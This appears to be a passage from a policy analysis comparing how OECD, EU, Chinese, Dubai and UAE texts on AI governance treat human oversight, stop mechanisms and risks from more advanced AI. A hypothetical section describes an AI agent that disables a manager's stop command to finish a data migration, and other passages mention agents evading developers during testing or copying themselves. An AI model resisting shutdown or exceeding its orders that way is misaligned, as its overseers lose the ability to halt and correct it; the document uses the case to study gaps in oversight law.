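The third difference is who has to act. The OECD asks each AI actor to manage risks according to its role and "ability to act". But some large-scale risks come from many developers together, for instance if competition leads all of them to shorten their testing. Each company might manage its own system's risks reasonably well and still leave that danger to the others. Principle 21 applies to risks from AI systems regardless of who causes them, though it doesn't assign responsibility for the planning either.

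The EU guidelines come a little closer to principle 21. They tie the level of safety measures to the magnitude of the risk and the system's capabilities, which resembles the principle's rule on proportionate effort but lacks its reference to catastrophe.

### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

The OECD first changed the text in November 2023, when it revised the definition of an AI system to cover generative AI. A system's objectives no longer had to be "human-defined" and could be "explicit or implicit". The principles could now cover systems whose goals nobody has written down, which the old definition had seemed to exclude. The new definition also recognises that systems differ in their "adaptiveness after deployment", but this does not address self-improvement, since a system can adapt to new data without becoming more capable or building a successor.

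A larger revision followed on 3 May 2024. In *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, Giardini and Fritz (2024) counted three new provisions. Two concern misinformation and information integrity. Under the third, now clause 1.4(b), there should be mechanisms for people to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour".

The OECD proposed this third provision in a report to ministers dated nine days before the revision, "in light of discussions on potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems". It named the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom convened in November 2023, where loss of control was a key topic. The concern is close to those behind Asilomar's longer-term principles, but the provision's documented source is the summit.

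Ministers adopted the proposed wording almost unchanged, adding "safely" and the qualification "as appropriate", but neither the clause nor the recitals mention loss of control, which was the reason for the clause. A reader who doesn't know the report could take the provision to be about faulty products. In practice it covers those too, since a chatbot that insults customers also exhibits undesired behaviour.

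The clause goes further on stopping a system than any of the 23 Asilomar principles, and resembles the duty in the guidelines that EPIC promoted in 2018. It offers only limited protection against loss of control, because an override helps only while the system still responds to it. The OECD does not ask developers to show that the mechanism would work on a system that resisted it.

The 2024 revision also replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight" and moved risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle. It did not add any mention of catastrophic risk, AGI or self-improvement, so the grades for principles 19 to 23 would be the same today.

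By 2023, the OECD was studying AGI separately from its AI principles. Its *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) reported "broad consensus among experts" that governments should plan for the possibility of AGI and mitigate its risks well before anyone develops it. *Evolving with innovation* (2024), an OECD blog post that gives its authors' own views, describes this separation as deliberate. It says the principles deal with "tangible AI risks" in areas such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy, while the organisation handles "hypothetical scenarios" in other ways, such as horizon scanning. Because the post reflects its authors' views in 2024, it cannot show that the drafters made the same choice in 2019.

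The OECD's 2026 edition of the Recommendation lists no revision after the one in May 2024. The committee must report to the Council by May 2029, within five years of that revision, on whether the text is still relevant.

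## From human control to human oversight

In 2017, Asilomar principle 16 and two European texts were about human control, and two of the three covered the choice of whether to give a machine a task at all. The EU's expert group used the phrase "human agency and oversight" in 2019, and the OECD adopted it in 2024 to replace "human determination". The oversight article of the EU's AI Act, also adopted in 2024, is mostly about supervising a machine that already has the task. The article made oversight a set of legal duties, but the EU has postponed them, and they will not apply to any system before 2 December 2027.

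### Three calls for control in 2017

Under Principle 16 on the Future of Life Institute's list, people choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" before the system acts. In Conn's (2017) *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene said it was "not clear what it would mean to violate that rule", because people build AI systems and so have in some sense delegated every decision the systems make. He took the principle to mean that people should choose knowingly which decisions a machine makes. For instance, someone has accepted that a walking robot will place its own feet without a person setting every footstep.

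Greene expected the principle to be much harder to follow with flexible, open-ended systems. An employer who tells a worker to solve a problem does not need to rule out murder or spending all the company's money. A machine may lack these unspoken limits, so Greene asked how anyone could delegate anything to it "without delegating everything".

The European Parliament's resolution, which Delvaux had drafted, came a few weeks after the principles. Paragraph 3 calls it essential to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times". This covers far more time than principle 16, but the Parliament did not define control or identify the humans. Recital AA defines a robot's autonomy as the ability to take and carry out decisions "independently of external control or influence". The two passages are compatible only if control means being able to step in, since nobody can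 direct every action of a machine that acts independently. Recital Q supports this reading, as it calls for building the "possibility of human control and verification" into automated decision-making by businesses and public authorities.

The third call came from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which represents employers, workers and other interest groups and advises the EU's institutions. On 31 May 2017, the committee adopted an opinion on AI on its own initiative. The vote was 159 to 3, with 14 abstentions, according to the Polish edition, EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017).

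In a press release from the European Economic and Social Committee (2017), the rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, called for a "human-in-command approach", in which machines remain machines and people keep control over them at all times. This technical control matches the Parliament's paragraph, but Muller also wanted people to decide "if, when and how" to use AI in everyday life, including which tasks to hand over to it. That demand covers the same ground as principle 16, and gives the choice to society as well as to the buyer of a system. The committee's opinion dealt with eleven areas of concern, including superintelligence.

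According to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, Muller also proposed that a person should decide when the risk is high, with a machine at most assisting. Under this proposal, a machine could decide in other cases, as long as a human could explain the reasons for the decision.

### How the choice became oversight

Principle 16 reached the EU Guidelines indirectly. Floridi and colleagues quoted it in *AI4People* to support their principle of autonomy, and added that people should be able to take back any decision they delegate. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence adopted their principle of autonomy but left out the sentence about delegation. Its draft of December 2018 gave consumers and users of AI the right to know that they are dealing with it, to decide whether to be subject to its decisions, to opt out and to withdraw. These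 rights would have let the loan applicant or the patient, and not only the bank or the hospital, choose whether to delegate a decision to AI, the choice described in principle 16.

The draft had a separate requirement on oversight, under the heading "Governance of AI Autonomy". The more autonomy a system had, the more testing and the stricter governance it needed. The group also wanted workers to be free to depart from a system's recommendation.

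In the final Guidelines of April 2019, the group combined the two subjects in a requirement called "human agency and oversight". The right to opt out became narrower. According to *Human Agency and Oversight*, a summary of the requirement, a key right is not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. EU data protection law already contained that right, which does not generally allow people to refuse a decision that an official makes with the help of AI.

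The Guidelines describe three modes of oversight:

- With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. The group thought this was often neither possible nor desirable.
- With a human on the loop, people can intervene while designing the system and then monitor its operation.
- With a human in command, people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decide when and how to use it in a particular situation. They can decide not to use it, or override what it decides.

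The third mode almost certainly comes from the EESC. Muller sat on the expert group, and according to EU Reporter, the EESC thought the Commission's plan for such a group took up the requests in its 2017 opinion. The EESC (2019) also repeated its call for human-in-command in January 2019, while the group was revising its draft. But the expert group changed the meaning. It shortened Muller's "if, when and how" to "when and how", gave the decision not to use a system as an example, and applied the choice to individual situations instead of people's daily lives.

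The Guidelines leave the choice of mode to the organisation. *Ethics Guidelines for AI* (Gasparotti and Hoffmann, 2019) summarises the clause as saying that a system needs more testing if people can oversee it less. The Guidelines also include a voluntary list of questions for companies, including whether they have a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely. Companies tried out the list from June to December 2019, and the group published a final version in July 2020, according to the European Commission.

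Under the OECD's much shorter clause of May 2019, companies and others who build or run AI should put safeguards in place, "such as capacity for human determination", that suit the context and the state of the art. The safeguards are meant to ensure respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The trade unions had asked for humans "in command", but the OECD did not use the phrase. It also did not explain "human determination", which could mean deciding each case, hearing appeals or setting the system's goals.

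### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the oversight article in April 2021. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) describes the proposal as requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that people could oversee them effectively during use. The adopted article, reproduced on the Commission's *Article 14* page, imposes the same core duty.

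The duty covers only high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first consists of systems for certain uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including some in employment, education, law enforcement, migration, essential services and the courts. The second consists of AI systems that are products already covered by EU safety law, or safety components of such products.

The provider, usually the developer, must supply the system in a form that lets the overseer understand its limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much, override its output or decide not to use it, and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on camera, two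 people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers, the organisations that use a system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and tell people when a listed system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

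Part of Article 14 comes from the Guidelines. The article gives the overseer the power to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system or to override its output. The Guidelines had put the same two powers under human-in-command, in nearly the same words, and the Act's recitals cite the Guidelines. Together with the *AI4People* paper, this documented borrowing connects principle 16 to a binding law, though none of the principle's own wording remains. Article 14 also requires measures "commensurate with the risks". Principle 21 uses the word "commensurate" too, but proportionality is a general rule of EU law, so the word need not have come from the principle.

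Article 14 was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to products a year later. An amendment published in July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, delays in writing the technical standards were among the main reasons. Under the amendment's text on EUR-Lex, systems on the market before the relevant new date are still exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

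The table compares the six texts.

| Text | What people control | Who | When | Against which failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principle 16, 2017 | Whether and how to delegate a decision | "Humans" | Before the system decides | Machines making decisions that nobody chose to give them |
| Parliament, paragraph 3, 2017 | Intelligent machines | "Humans" | At all times | None named |
| EESC opinion, 2017 | Machines, and whether, when and how to use AI | People, including society as a whole | Before use and at all times | Loss of safety, privacy or autonomy |
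| EU Guidelines, 2019 | Single decisions, the system's operation or its overall use | Depends on the mode | During design and use | Loss of human autonomy, other adverse effects |
| OECD clause 1.2(b), 2019 | Left open | Whoever builds or runs the system provides safeguards | Throughout the lifecycle | Breaches of rights and democratic values |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system's operation and output | People whom the deployer assigns | While the system is in use | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |

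### A credit score

Suppose a bank buys software that scores loan applicants. The software gives low scores to people who recently moved to the country, because it has little data on them, so the bank turns down one who could easily have repaid.

The bank satisfies principle 16 if its managers deliberately chose to let the software score applicants, even if nobody checks the refusal. Paragraph 3 of the Parliament's resolution requires somebody to have control over the software, but it is unclear whether a yearly review would be enough. Under Muller's rule, someone must first judge how much is at stake. If a mortgage counts as high-risk, a loan officer has to make the decision and the score is only advice.

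The Guidelines would let the bank choose to have an officer approve each decision, monitor refusal rates for signs of trouble, or process newcomers' applications without the software. A working way to appeal to a human would probably satisfy the OECD clause.

Article 14 is the most demanding of these texts. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives credit scoring as an example of a high-risk use with the December 2027 deadline. A company that sells scoring software to a bank would have to make sure the bank's staff could understand the software's weakness with thin credit files and override a score. The bank would have to train those staff and give them the authority to overrule the software, and it would have to tell applicants that it uses such a system. A regulator could fine either company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for failing to comply. But neither Article 14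 nor Article 26 gives applicants a say in whether software scores them. The bank could also avoid the new duties for years by keeping a system it bought before the deadline without significantly changing its design.

### An agent that resists shutdown

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to move its records to new servers. A manager sees a mistake halfway through and orders the agent to stop. The agent treats the order as an obstacle to its task, disables the stop command and carries on.

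The company met principle 16 when it chose to delegate the job. The agent arguably then made a decision nobody had given it, whether to obey the order, but this is Greene's problem of unspoken limits, which the principle does not solve. Paragraph 3 is much clearer. The company no longer has control, so it fails both the standard of control "at all times" and the first half of human-in-command. The vaguest wording of 2017 therefore covers this failure best, although the Parliament included no duty to prevent it.

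Under the Guidelines, an agent that people struggle to oversee needs more testing before use, and the company should check beforehand that it can abort the operation. The 2019 OECD clause is too general to settle the matter.

Article 14 probably would not apply, because moving ordinary company records is not a high-risk use. If the company used the same agent to screen job applicants, the provider would have to supply a stop button. A provider whose agent can disable the button would struggle to show that people can oversee the agent "effectively". But the article does not expressly require testing whether the system would resist being stopped. It also applies only while the system is in use, so it does not cover an agent that evades its developers during training or internal testing.

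Stopping a system safely can also be difficult. A bank that switches off its scoring software can give the waiting applications to staff, but an agent that halts halfway through a transfer may leave incomplete records at both the source and the destination. The "safe state" that Article 14 requires therefore needs to be planned before anyone presses the stop button.

### Whether overseers catch errors

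All these duties depend on the person watching noticing when something goes wrong. John Havens, who led an AI ethics programme at the engineering association IEEE, told Conn in 2017 that the most dangerous situation was when people hear that a system works 99% of the time and they can just sit there. Havens was referring to research on systems such as self-driving cars. It found that people stop paying attention when problems are rare and then struggle to refocus when one occurs, which suggests that they may oversee more reliable systems less well.

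The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, considers oversight effective only if human involvement has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for example by preventing harm. This test is stricter than Article 14's, since a provider can build every feature the article requires without anyone ever catching a mistake.

The EDPS's paper also lists common assumptions about overseers that the EDPS considers wrong, including that automation does not influence human judgment, that human operators have the authority to decide, that a system will hand unusual cases to a person, and that people and machines work better together. Most of these assumptions matter for the credit score. The software may not flag a newcomer's application as unusual, the officer may trust the low score, and an officer who doesn't trust it may not be allowed to overrule it. The paper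 is guidance and does not measure how often overseers miss errors, but in it a regulator warns that adding a person does not by itself make a system safe.

Human review can also miss most errors when it covers only a small sample. If the bank's software wrongly refuses 100 applicants out of 10,000, and an officer rechecks a random 200 applications, the officer will on average see two of the errors. Even a perfect reviewer would miss the other 98, unless the two revealed a pattern that the bank then investigated.

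Article 14 deals with over-reliance only by requiring that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. The draft European standard on human oversight, German standards body DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), goes further with a section on testing for it. The draft was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN.

The draft also has a section on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Roman Yampolskiy had raised that problem with Conn in 2017, saying that people are "simply not quick enough" to control events such as automated trading. One of the draft's three categories of oversight is retrospective review, in which a person looks at what the system has already done. This may be sensible for a credit score, which a bank can correct, but it falls far short of control at all times and would be little use against an agent that has already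 disabled the stop command.

### Enforceable, but for fewer cases

Oversight arguably made a vague principle enforceable. Nobody could have taken a bank to court for violating principle 16, and Greene could not tell what a violation would look like. Articles 14 and 26 specify who must act and what the overseer must be able to do, and the Act attaches fines. The postponement weakens this reading but does not refute it, because the amendment changed the dates and left the core duty alone. A bigger weakness is that a company can comply on paper even if its overseer catches very little.

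The other reading is that the drafters dropped both the prior choice of whether to delegate and the case of a system that people cannot stop. The first was partly lost. The EU's lawmakers made that choice themselves for a few uses, such as social scoring, by prohibiting them. For everything else, Article 14 leaves the decision to buy a system to the deployer and gives an overseer only the power to set the system aside in a particular situation. The people whom the system judges lost the most, because the expert group's draft would have let them opt out, while the Act mainly entitles them to be told about its use.

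Principle 16 never covered a system that does not stop when told to, so later texts could not have dropped that case from it. The Parliament and the EESC did cover it, with the phrase "at all times", but Article 14 of the AI Act replaced this with "during the period in which they are in use" and a stop button that is presumed to work. The Act addresses loss of control elsewhere, in its rules for the most capable general-purpose models. The recital on those rules refers to "unintended issues of control", a phrase that governments had used in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023.

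## China's 2019 clause on more advanced AI

On 17 June 2019, a committee of Chinese experts published eight principles for governing AI. The last sentence of the eighth concerns the potential risks of future, more advanced AI. The G20 principles, which China had accepted at a ministers' meeting in Tsukuba that ended on 9 June, contain nothing similar. But the Chinese sentence does not mention catastrophe, AGI or superintelligence. Analysts still disagree about how far Chinese officials share foreign worries about extreme risks.

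### The committee and its standing

China's Ministry of Science and Technology set up the committee in early 2019 to research AI policy and find areas for international cooperation. New America's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019) lists seven members, including the chairman, Xue Lan, a technology policy scholar at Tsinghua University. Three others came from universities, one from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and one each from the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii. An official preface to the Chinese text, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), describes an online call for suggestions, repeated expert discussions and a wide consultation. Neither account identifies who wrote the sentence on more advanced AI.

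Descriptions of the text's official weight vary. Liu's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019), written for the state broadcaster CGTN, called the committee "the AI branch of the Chinese government". AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the principles as enacted by the central government, but also calls them "aspirational". "Enacted" is misleading, because the committee advises a ministry and cannot make law. The committee says in the text's opening paragraph that everyone concerned with AI development "should" follow the principles, and it sets no penalties.

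The principles are therefore soft law, though they have more standing than a university's or a company's code. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, called them the most official statement of the country's approach to AI ethics up to that point.

### One sentence in two translations

The committee calls for continuing research into the potential risks of future, more advanced AI, and for efforts to anticipate them (对未来更高级人工智能的潜在风险持续开展研究和预判). It adds, in the second half of the sentence, the aim of ensuring that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humankind (确保人工智能始终朝着有利于人类的方向发展).

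The state newspaper China Daily published the official English version, the committee's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The best-known unofficial translation is in DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019).

| Chinese | Literal meaning | Official English | DigiChina |
|---|---|---|---|
| 持续开展研究和预判 | Keep researching and anticipating | "Continuous research and foresight" | "Continue to research and anticipate" |
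| 未来更高级人工智能 | Future, more advanced AI | "higher level of AI in the future" | "increasingly advanced AI" |
| 有利于人类 | Beneficial to humankind | "beneficial for human society" | "beneficial to society" |

The key word, 更高级, is a comparative that means "more advanced" or "higher-level". The official English, "Higher level of AI", is awkward, but it places the advanced AI in the future, as the Chinese does. DigiChina's translation instead applies "future" to the risks and describes the AI as already advancing. A reader of DigiChina's version might think of slightly better facial recognition a year from now, while the official English is more likely to suggest a different kind of system. The Chinese covers both, since the committee did not specify how much more advanced the AI has to be.

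Neither translation justifies interpreting the sentence as a reference to AGI. Chinese has an established term for AGI, 通用人工智能, and the committee did not use it. However, both translators weakened the ending by writing "society" where the committee wrote about benefit to humankind, which is closer to Asilomar's concern with humanity as a whole.

### What the committee asked for

The committee put the sentence under "agile governance", the principle that officials and developers should keep finding and resolving risks as AI develops. A separate principle, "safety and controllability", covers robustness, audits and the ability to assess and control AI systems. The document therefore treats future AI as a subject for study and applies its engineering demands to AI in general.

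The sentence has no subject of its own, so grammatically it applies to all the parties in the opening paragraph, from ministries to users, and gives no developer a specific duty. If a company found that its newest model could copy itself to other computers, the sentence would support research on the problem but would not require the company to stop or even to report the problem.

The clause resembles Asilomar principles 19, 20 and 21. The committee at least assumed that AI would go beyond its present level, in the spirit of principle 19, on capability caution. It asked for research but, unlike principle 20, said nothing about the size of the change or the resources needed. It also left out principle 21's requirement that efforts be proportionate to the risk, so under the clause a small risk and an enormous one deserve the same research and foresight. By the standard applied to the OECD and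 EU texts, the clause is a weakened version of all three, but it is in the body of the Chinese principles, whereas the OECD's nearest equivalents to principles 19 and 20 are in recitals.

### The Beijing AI Principles

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, released three weeks earlier by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, name the systems that the committee did not specify. Their final clause, on long-term planning, encourages "continuous research on the potential risks" of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence, and recommends "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial to society and nature. The academy, a research institute backed by the science ministry and the city government, dates the release to 25 May 2019, while New America gives 28 May.

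TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), a commentary published four days before China's national principles, called the OECD's principles "bland" and credited the Beijing drafters with acknowledging the risks of AGI and superintelligence.

The Beijing clause is very probably the model for the national one, or else the same person wrote both. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the Beijing drafting and sat on the national committee. The official English versions share the words "to ensure that AI will always be beneficial", and both begin with continuous research. The national text has the same sequence of ideas in Chinese, from continuing research to potential risks to AI that is always beneficial, although a translator could have made the English texts more alike than the Chinese ones.

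If the Beijing clause was the model, the committee replaced "AGI" and "superintelligence" with "more advanced AI" and dropped the reference to strategic designs. It also made the call for research a little firmer, since the Beijing clause said only that research should be encouraged. No known draft of the national principles contains "AGI", so there is no proof that anyone removed the term. The committee may have wanted a phrase that would not become outdated, or one that members who doubted AGI could accept.

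### Possible links to Asilomar

The best evidence of a connection with Asilomar also involves Zeng. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compares 27 sets of AI principles from around the world and puts the Asilomar list first. It counts how many of ten topics each set covers, using chosen keywords and words with similar meanings added by software. One of the topics is AGI and superintelligence, which most of the sets do not cover. The paper therefore recommends "long-term strategic design" for both, so that people can prepare for the risks. It also cites the Asilomar list for the view that self-improvement in an advanced AI system calls for great caution.

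A research centre of the Ministry of Science and Technology funded the paper, which came out a few months before the ministry set up the committee. A future member of the committee had therefore already studied the Asilomar principles and concluded that new principles should cover AGI. The phrase "strategic designs" appeared in the Beijing principles five months after the paper.

This is a plausible route from Asilomar to the national principles, but the wording does not confirm it. The Chinese sentence contains neither "catastrophic or existential risks" nor the rule about expected impact. Its "more advanced AI" resembles the "advanced AI" of Asilomar principle 20, but both are ordinary phrases. Zeng and colleagues also argued against directly adopting any one set of principles, and the 27 sets they studied included OpenAI's charter.

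Another candidate was Chinese: a principle issued by the internet company Tencent in 2018 on ensuring that any future AGI or superintelligence "serves the interests of humanity". Tse quoted it in a talk to a Future of Life Institute conference in January 2019 (*Towards a global community of shared future in AGI*, Tse 2019). Tencent's principle is about as close to the second half of the committee's sentence as anything in the Asilomar list.

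Tse's slides also quote three people who joined the committee weeks later. Zeng had described a course meant to help students "prevent existential and potential risks". Zhou Bowen, of JD.com, saw no timetable for AGI but listed seven technical challenges on the way to it. Huang Tiejun, of Peking University, had made a forecast that Tse presented as AGI within 15 to 30 years. Huang was responding to an open letter from the institute, signed by Hawking and Musk. Tse was trying to persuade the audience that cooperation with China was possible, so he had reason to pick the most promising remarks. Still, nearly half the committee had talked publicly about AGI or existential risk before it began writing.

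They did not do so when they presented the principles. Zhang (2019) reported in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* that Xue listed data privacy, machine ethics, safety and misuse such as deepfake videos. Zeng said that about 40 countries and international organisations had published guidelines, but did not single out Asilomar. Zeng also said that many engineers had no training in judging the long-term social and economic effects of their work. Li Renhan, a committee member from Shanghai University, said that AI was "not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think".

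Soon afterwards, Huang co-wrote a survey with a similar focus, *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020). It cited the national and Beijing principles together, then reduced the common content of AI principles to security and privacy, safety and reliability, transparency, accountability and fairness. Its opening examples were a fatal car crash, parole decisions and loan applications.

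### From "more advanced AI" to "loss of control"

Later Chinese texts increasingly emphasized human control and eventually named the loss of that control as a risk, but they did not keep the phrase "more advanced AI."

| Text | Issued by | On control |
|---|---|---|
| Governance Principles, June 2019 | The ministry's expert committee | AI should be "controllable"; loss of control not mentioned |
| Ethical norms, September 2021 | The same committee | AI "always under human control" |
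| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Xi Jinping and the foreign ministry | AI "always remains under human control" |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 | National standards committee | Loss of human control listed as a risk |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | The same | More concern about loss of control |
| Speech in Shanghai, July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Measures to "forestall loss of control" |

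Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, sees the 2021 norms as the first hint that worries about the most advanced AI had entered Chinese policy. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, cautions that the norms were soft law from a single ministry and did not necessarily represent the leadership's views. He told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that before ChatGPT the science ministry was the only part of the government to refer to such safety issues.

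The Initiative of October 2023 came from China's top leadership and clearly draws on the 2019 principles. In the Chinese text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, the first proposal repeats two long phrases from the committee's first principle, on common well-being as the goal of AI and on social security and human rights as its preconditions. It then repeats the ending of the 2019 sentence on more advanced AI almost character for character, adding only that AI should benefit the progress of human civilisation. But the passage is about a "people-centred" approach to AI in general, and it omits the reference to research on future AI that gave the ending a particular meaning in 2019.

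The opening paragraph of the English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, refers to "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after releasing the Initiative.

The standards committee's framework was the first of these texts to treat loss of control as a separate risk. The voluntary 2024 version listed it alongside bias, misinformation, cybersecurity and easier access to biological and chemical weapons. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that version 2.0 showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

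In October 2025 China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarises it as a commitment to better ethics guidelines, risk monitoring and safety oversight, in a chapter on what the state will support and promote. Binding law is thus still closer to the general language of 2019 than to the framework.

The most senior statement so far came on 17 July 2026, when Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and that people must keep refining measures against loss of control (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). In DigiChina's forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She added that the speech left unclear whether Chinese leaders worry about alignment as researchers abroad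 understand it, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

### Early concern or general formula

Several analysts would be wary of reading much into the 2019 sentence. Sheehan points out that leaders had for years called for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", in contexts that suggested they meant national security and sovereign control. The committee used the same phrase in its opening paragraph. MERICS reads "societal security" in the principles as stability on the Communist Party's terms. It describes the long-term challenges that worried the leadership as matters such as unemployment and changes in social ethics, and "potential risks" could easily refer to those.

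China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is even more sceptical, and warns against believing that Chinese and Western views on safety are converging. Its example of imagined convergence is a safety pledge that Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. Part of the problem is that the word 安全 means both safety and security. The 2019 sentence avoids this ambiguity by using 风险, the word for risk.

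Others see an older and more substantial concern. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a 2026 compilation by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists Xue and Zeng among the leaders of the AI safety institute China founded in 2025. By February 2026 Zeng was much blunter. According to China Daily, an official outlet, he warned that even small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could have "catastrophic consequences". But people's later views are poor evidence of what they meant in 2019, especially because ChatGPT changed the debate in China as much as elsewhere.

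The drafting history is better evidence, and it suggests that a few scientists were really concerned. Zeng had recommended long-term planning for AGI in a paper the ministry funded, then led the drafting of a clause that named AGI, then sat on the committee that wrote a very similar sentence without naming it. The national standards committee showed similar concern in its 2019 white paper on AI security, which warned that autonomy could lead to algorithmic "self-improvement".

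There is much less reason to think that the leadership shared the concern. The foreign ministry reused the end of the sentence as a general formula four years later, and Xi did not speak publicly of losing control of AI until 2026. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the DigiChina forum, attributed the delay to decision makers treating the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind. That would also explain why the ministry could publish a sentence on future AI in 2019 without attaching a duty to it. Still, at least one ministry had put the subject in writing, so any general explanation for governments' silence that year has to account for the sentence.

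## Dubai, Russia and the United Kingdom, 2019–2021

Like China's expert committee, Dubai's digital office, the British government and a Russian industry alliance wrote about future AI, a subject the OECD and G20 principles left out. Dubai's text appeared in January 2019, and the British and Russian texts followed in the autumn of 2021. All three are soft law, and they differ in how clearly they name the systems they cover.

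| Text | Wording on future AI | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Dubai's AI Principles, January 2019 | Plan for AI systems that become "increasingly intelligent" | Nobody named |
| UK National AI Strategy, September 2021 | Take seriously the risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" | The Office for AI and other parts of government |
| Russian AI Code of Ethics, October 2021 | Control of self-improvement; "strong" AI under state control | Companies and others who sign up, and "the state" |

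### Dubai's plan for "increasingly intelligent" systems

Smart Dubai, the office then responsible for the emirate's digital services, launched an "Ethical AI Toolkit" on 8 January 2019. It contains principles, detailed guidelines, and a questionnaire that developers can use to assess their own systems. The principles are grouped under ethics, security, humanity and inclusiveness. Under "humanity", Dubai calls for a plan for "a future in which AI systems become increasingly intelligent".

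*Dubai, United Arab Emirates*, Song's case study for a United Nations initiative on smart cities, reproduces this line and 11 others as headings, without any clauses beneath them. The heading alone does not mention AGI, superintelligence or self-improvement, and it gives no reason for the plan, so a city could satisfy it by preparing for more capable traffic software. The most similar Asilomar principle is principle 20, which also calls for planning without saying whether the change will be good or bad.

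### What the UAE left out in 2022

In December 2022 the federal government of the United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai, issued national guidelines. According to Song, the federal AI office worked on them with Dubai's AI Lab and referred to the city's guidelines. The UAE government's *AI Ethics* (2022) repeats many of the headings in Dubai's guidelines almost word for word.

| Dubai heading, 2019 | UAE guidelines, 2022 |
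|---|---|
| Fair, accountable, transparent and explainable AI (four headings) | Principles 1 to 4 |
| Safe, secure and controllable by humans | Guideline under principle 5 |
| Unable to "autonomously hurt, destroy or deceive humans" | Guideline under principle 5 |
| Human values and benefit to society | Principle 6 |
| A plan for increasingly intelligent AI | Absent |
| AI governance as a global effort | In part: nations should cooperate on autonomous weapons |
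| Benefits shared throughout society | In the guidelines on fairness |
| Human values, freedom and dignity | In part: guidelines on human rights and dignity |
| Privacy | Principle 8 |

The call for a plan is the only one of the 12 headings without even a partial counterpart. The body of the document does not include the call either, and contains nothing on AGI or superintelligence. "Self-improvement" appears in the definition of AI, as one of the functions that people associate with human intelligence.

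Two passages come close to addressing loss of control. One says humanity should "retain the power to govern itself", with AI assisting. The other says it should always be possible to shut down a harmful system "in the most extreme cases". But that sentence follows one about training parents, nurses and social workers to notice when AI is influencing someone, so it is probably not about a system that resists its operators.

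The federal drafters copied the Dubai heading just before the omitted one, so they almost certainly saw the call for a plan and chose not to use it. This differs from Axel Voss's deletion in Brussels because Dubai's principles were not a draft of the federal guidelines. The drafters did not explain the omission. The guidelines apply only to AI that makes or informs "significant decisions", such as a court ruling or a bank loan. A plan for future systems fits poorly within that scope, but so does the line on autonomous weapons that the drafters included.

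### Traces of Asilomar in the Emirates

That line on weapons is part of the best evidence for a link with Asilomar. Under the two security headings taken from Dubai, the UAE guidelines share three phrases with the Asilomar list:

- Nations should avoid "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons", the same seven words as in principle 18.
- There should be active cooperation "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", which is how principle 5 ends.
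- AI systems should be verifiably secure "throughout their operational lifetime", as in principle 6.

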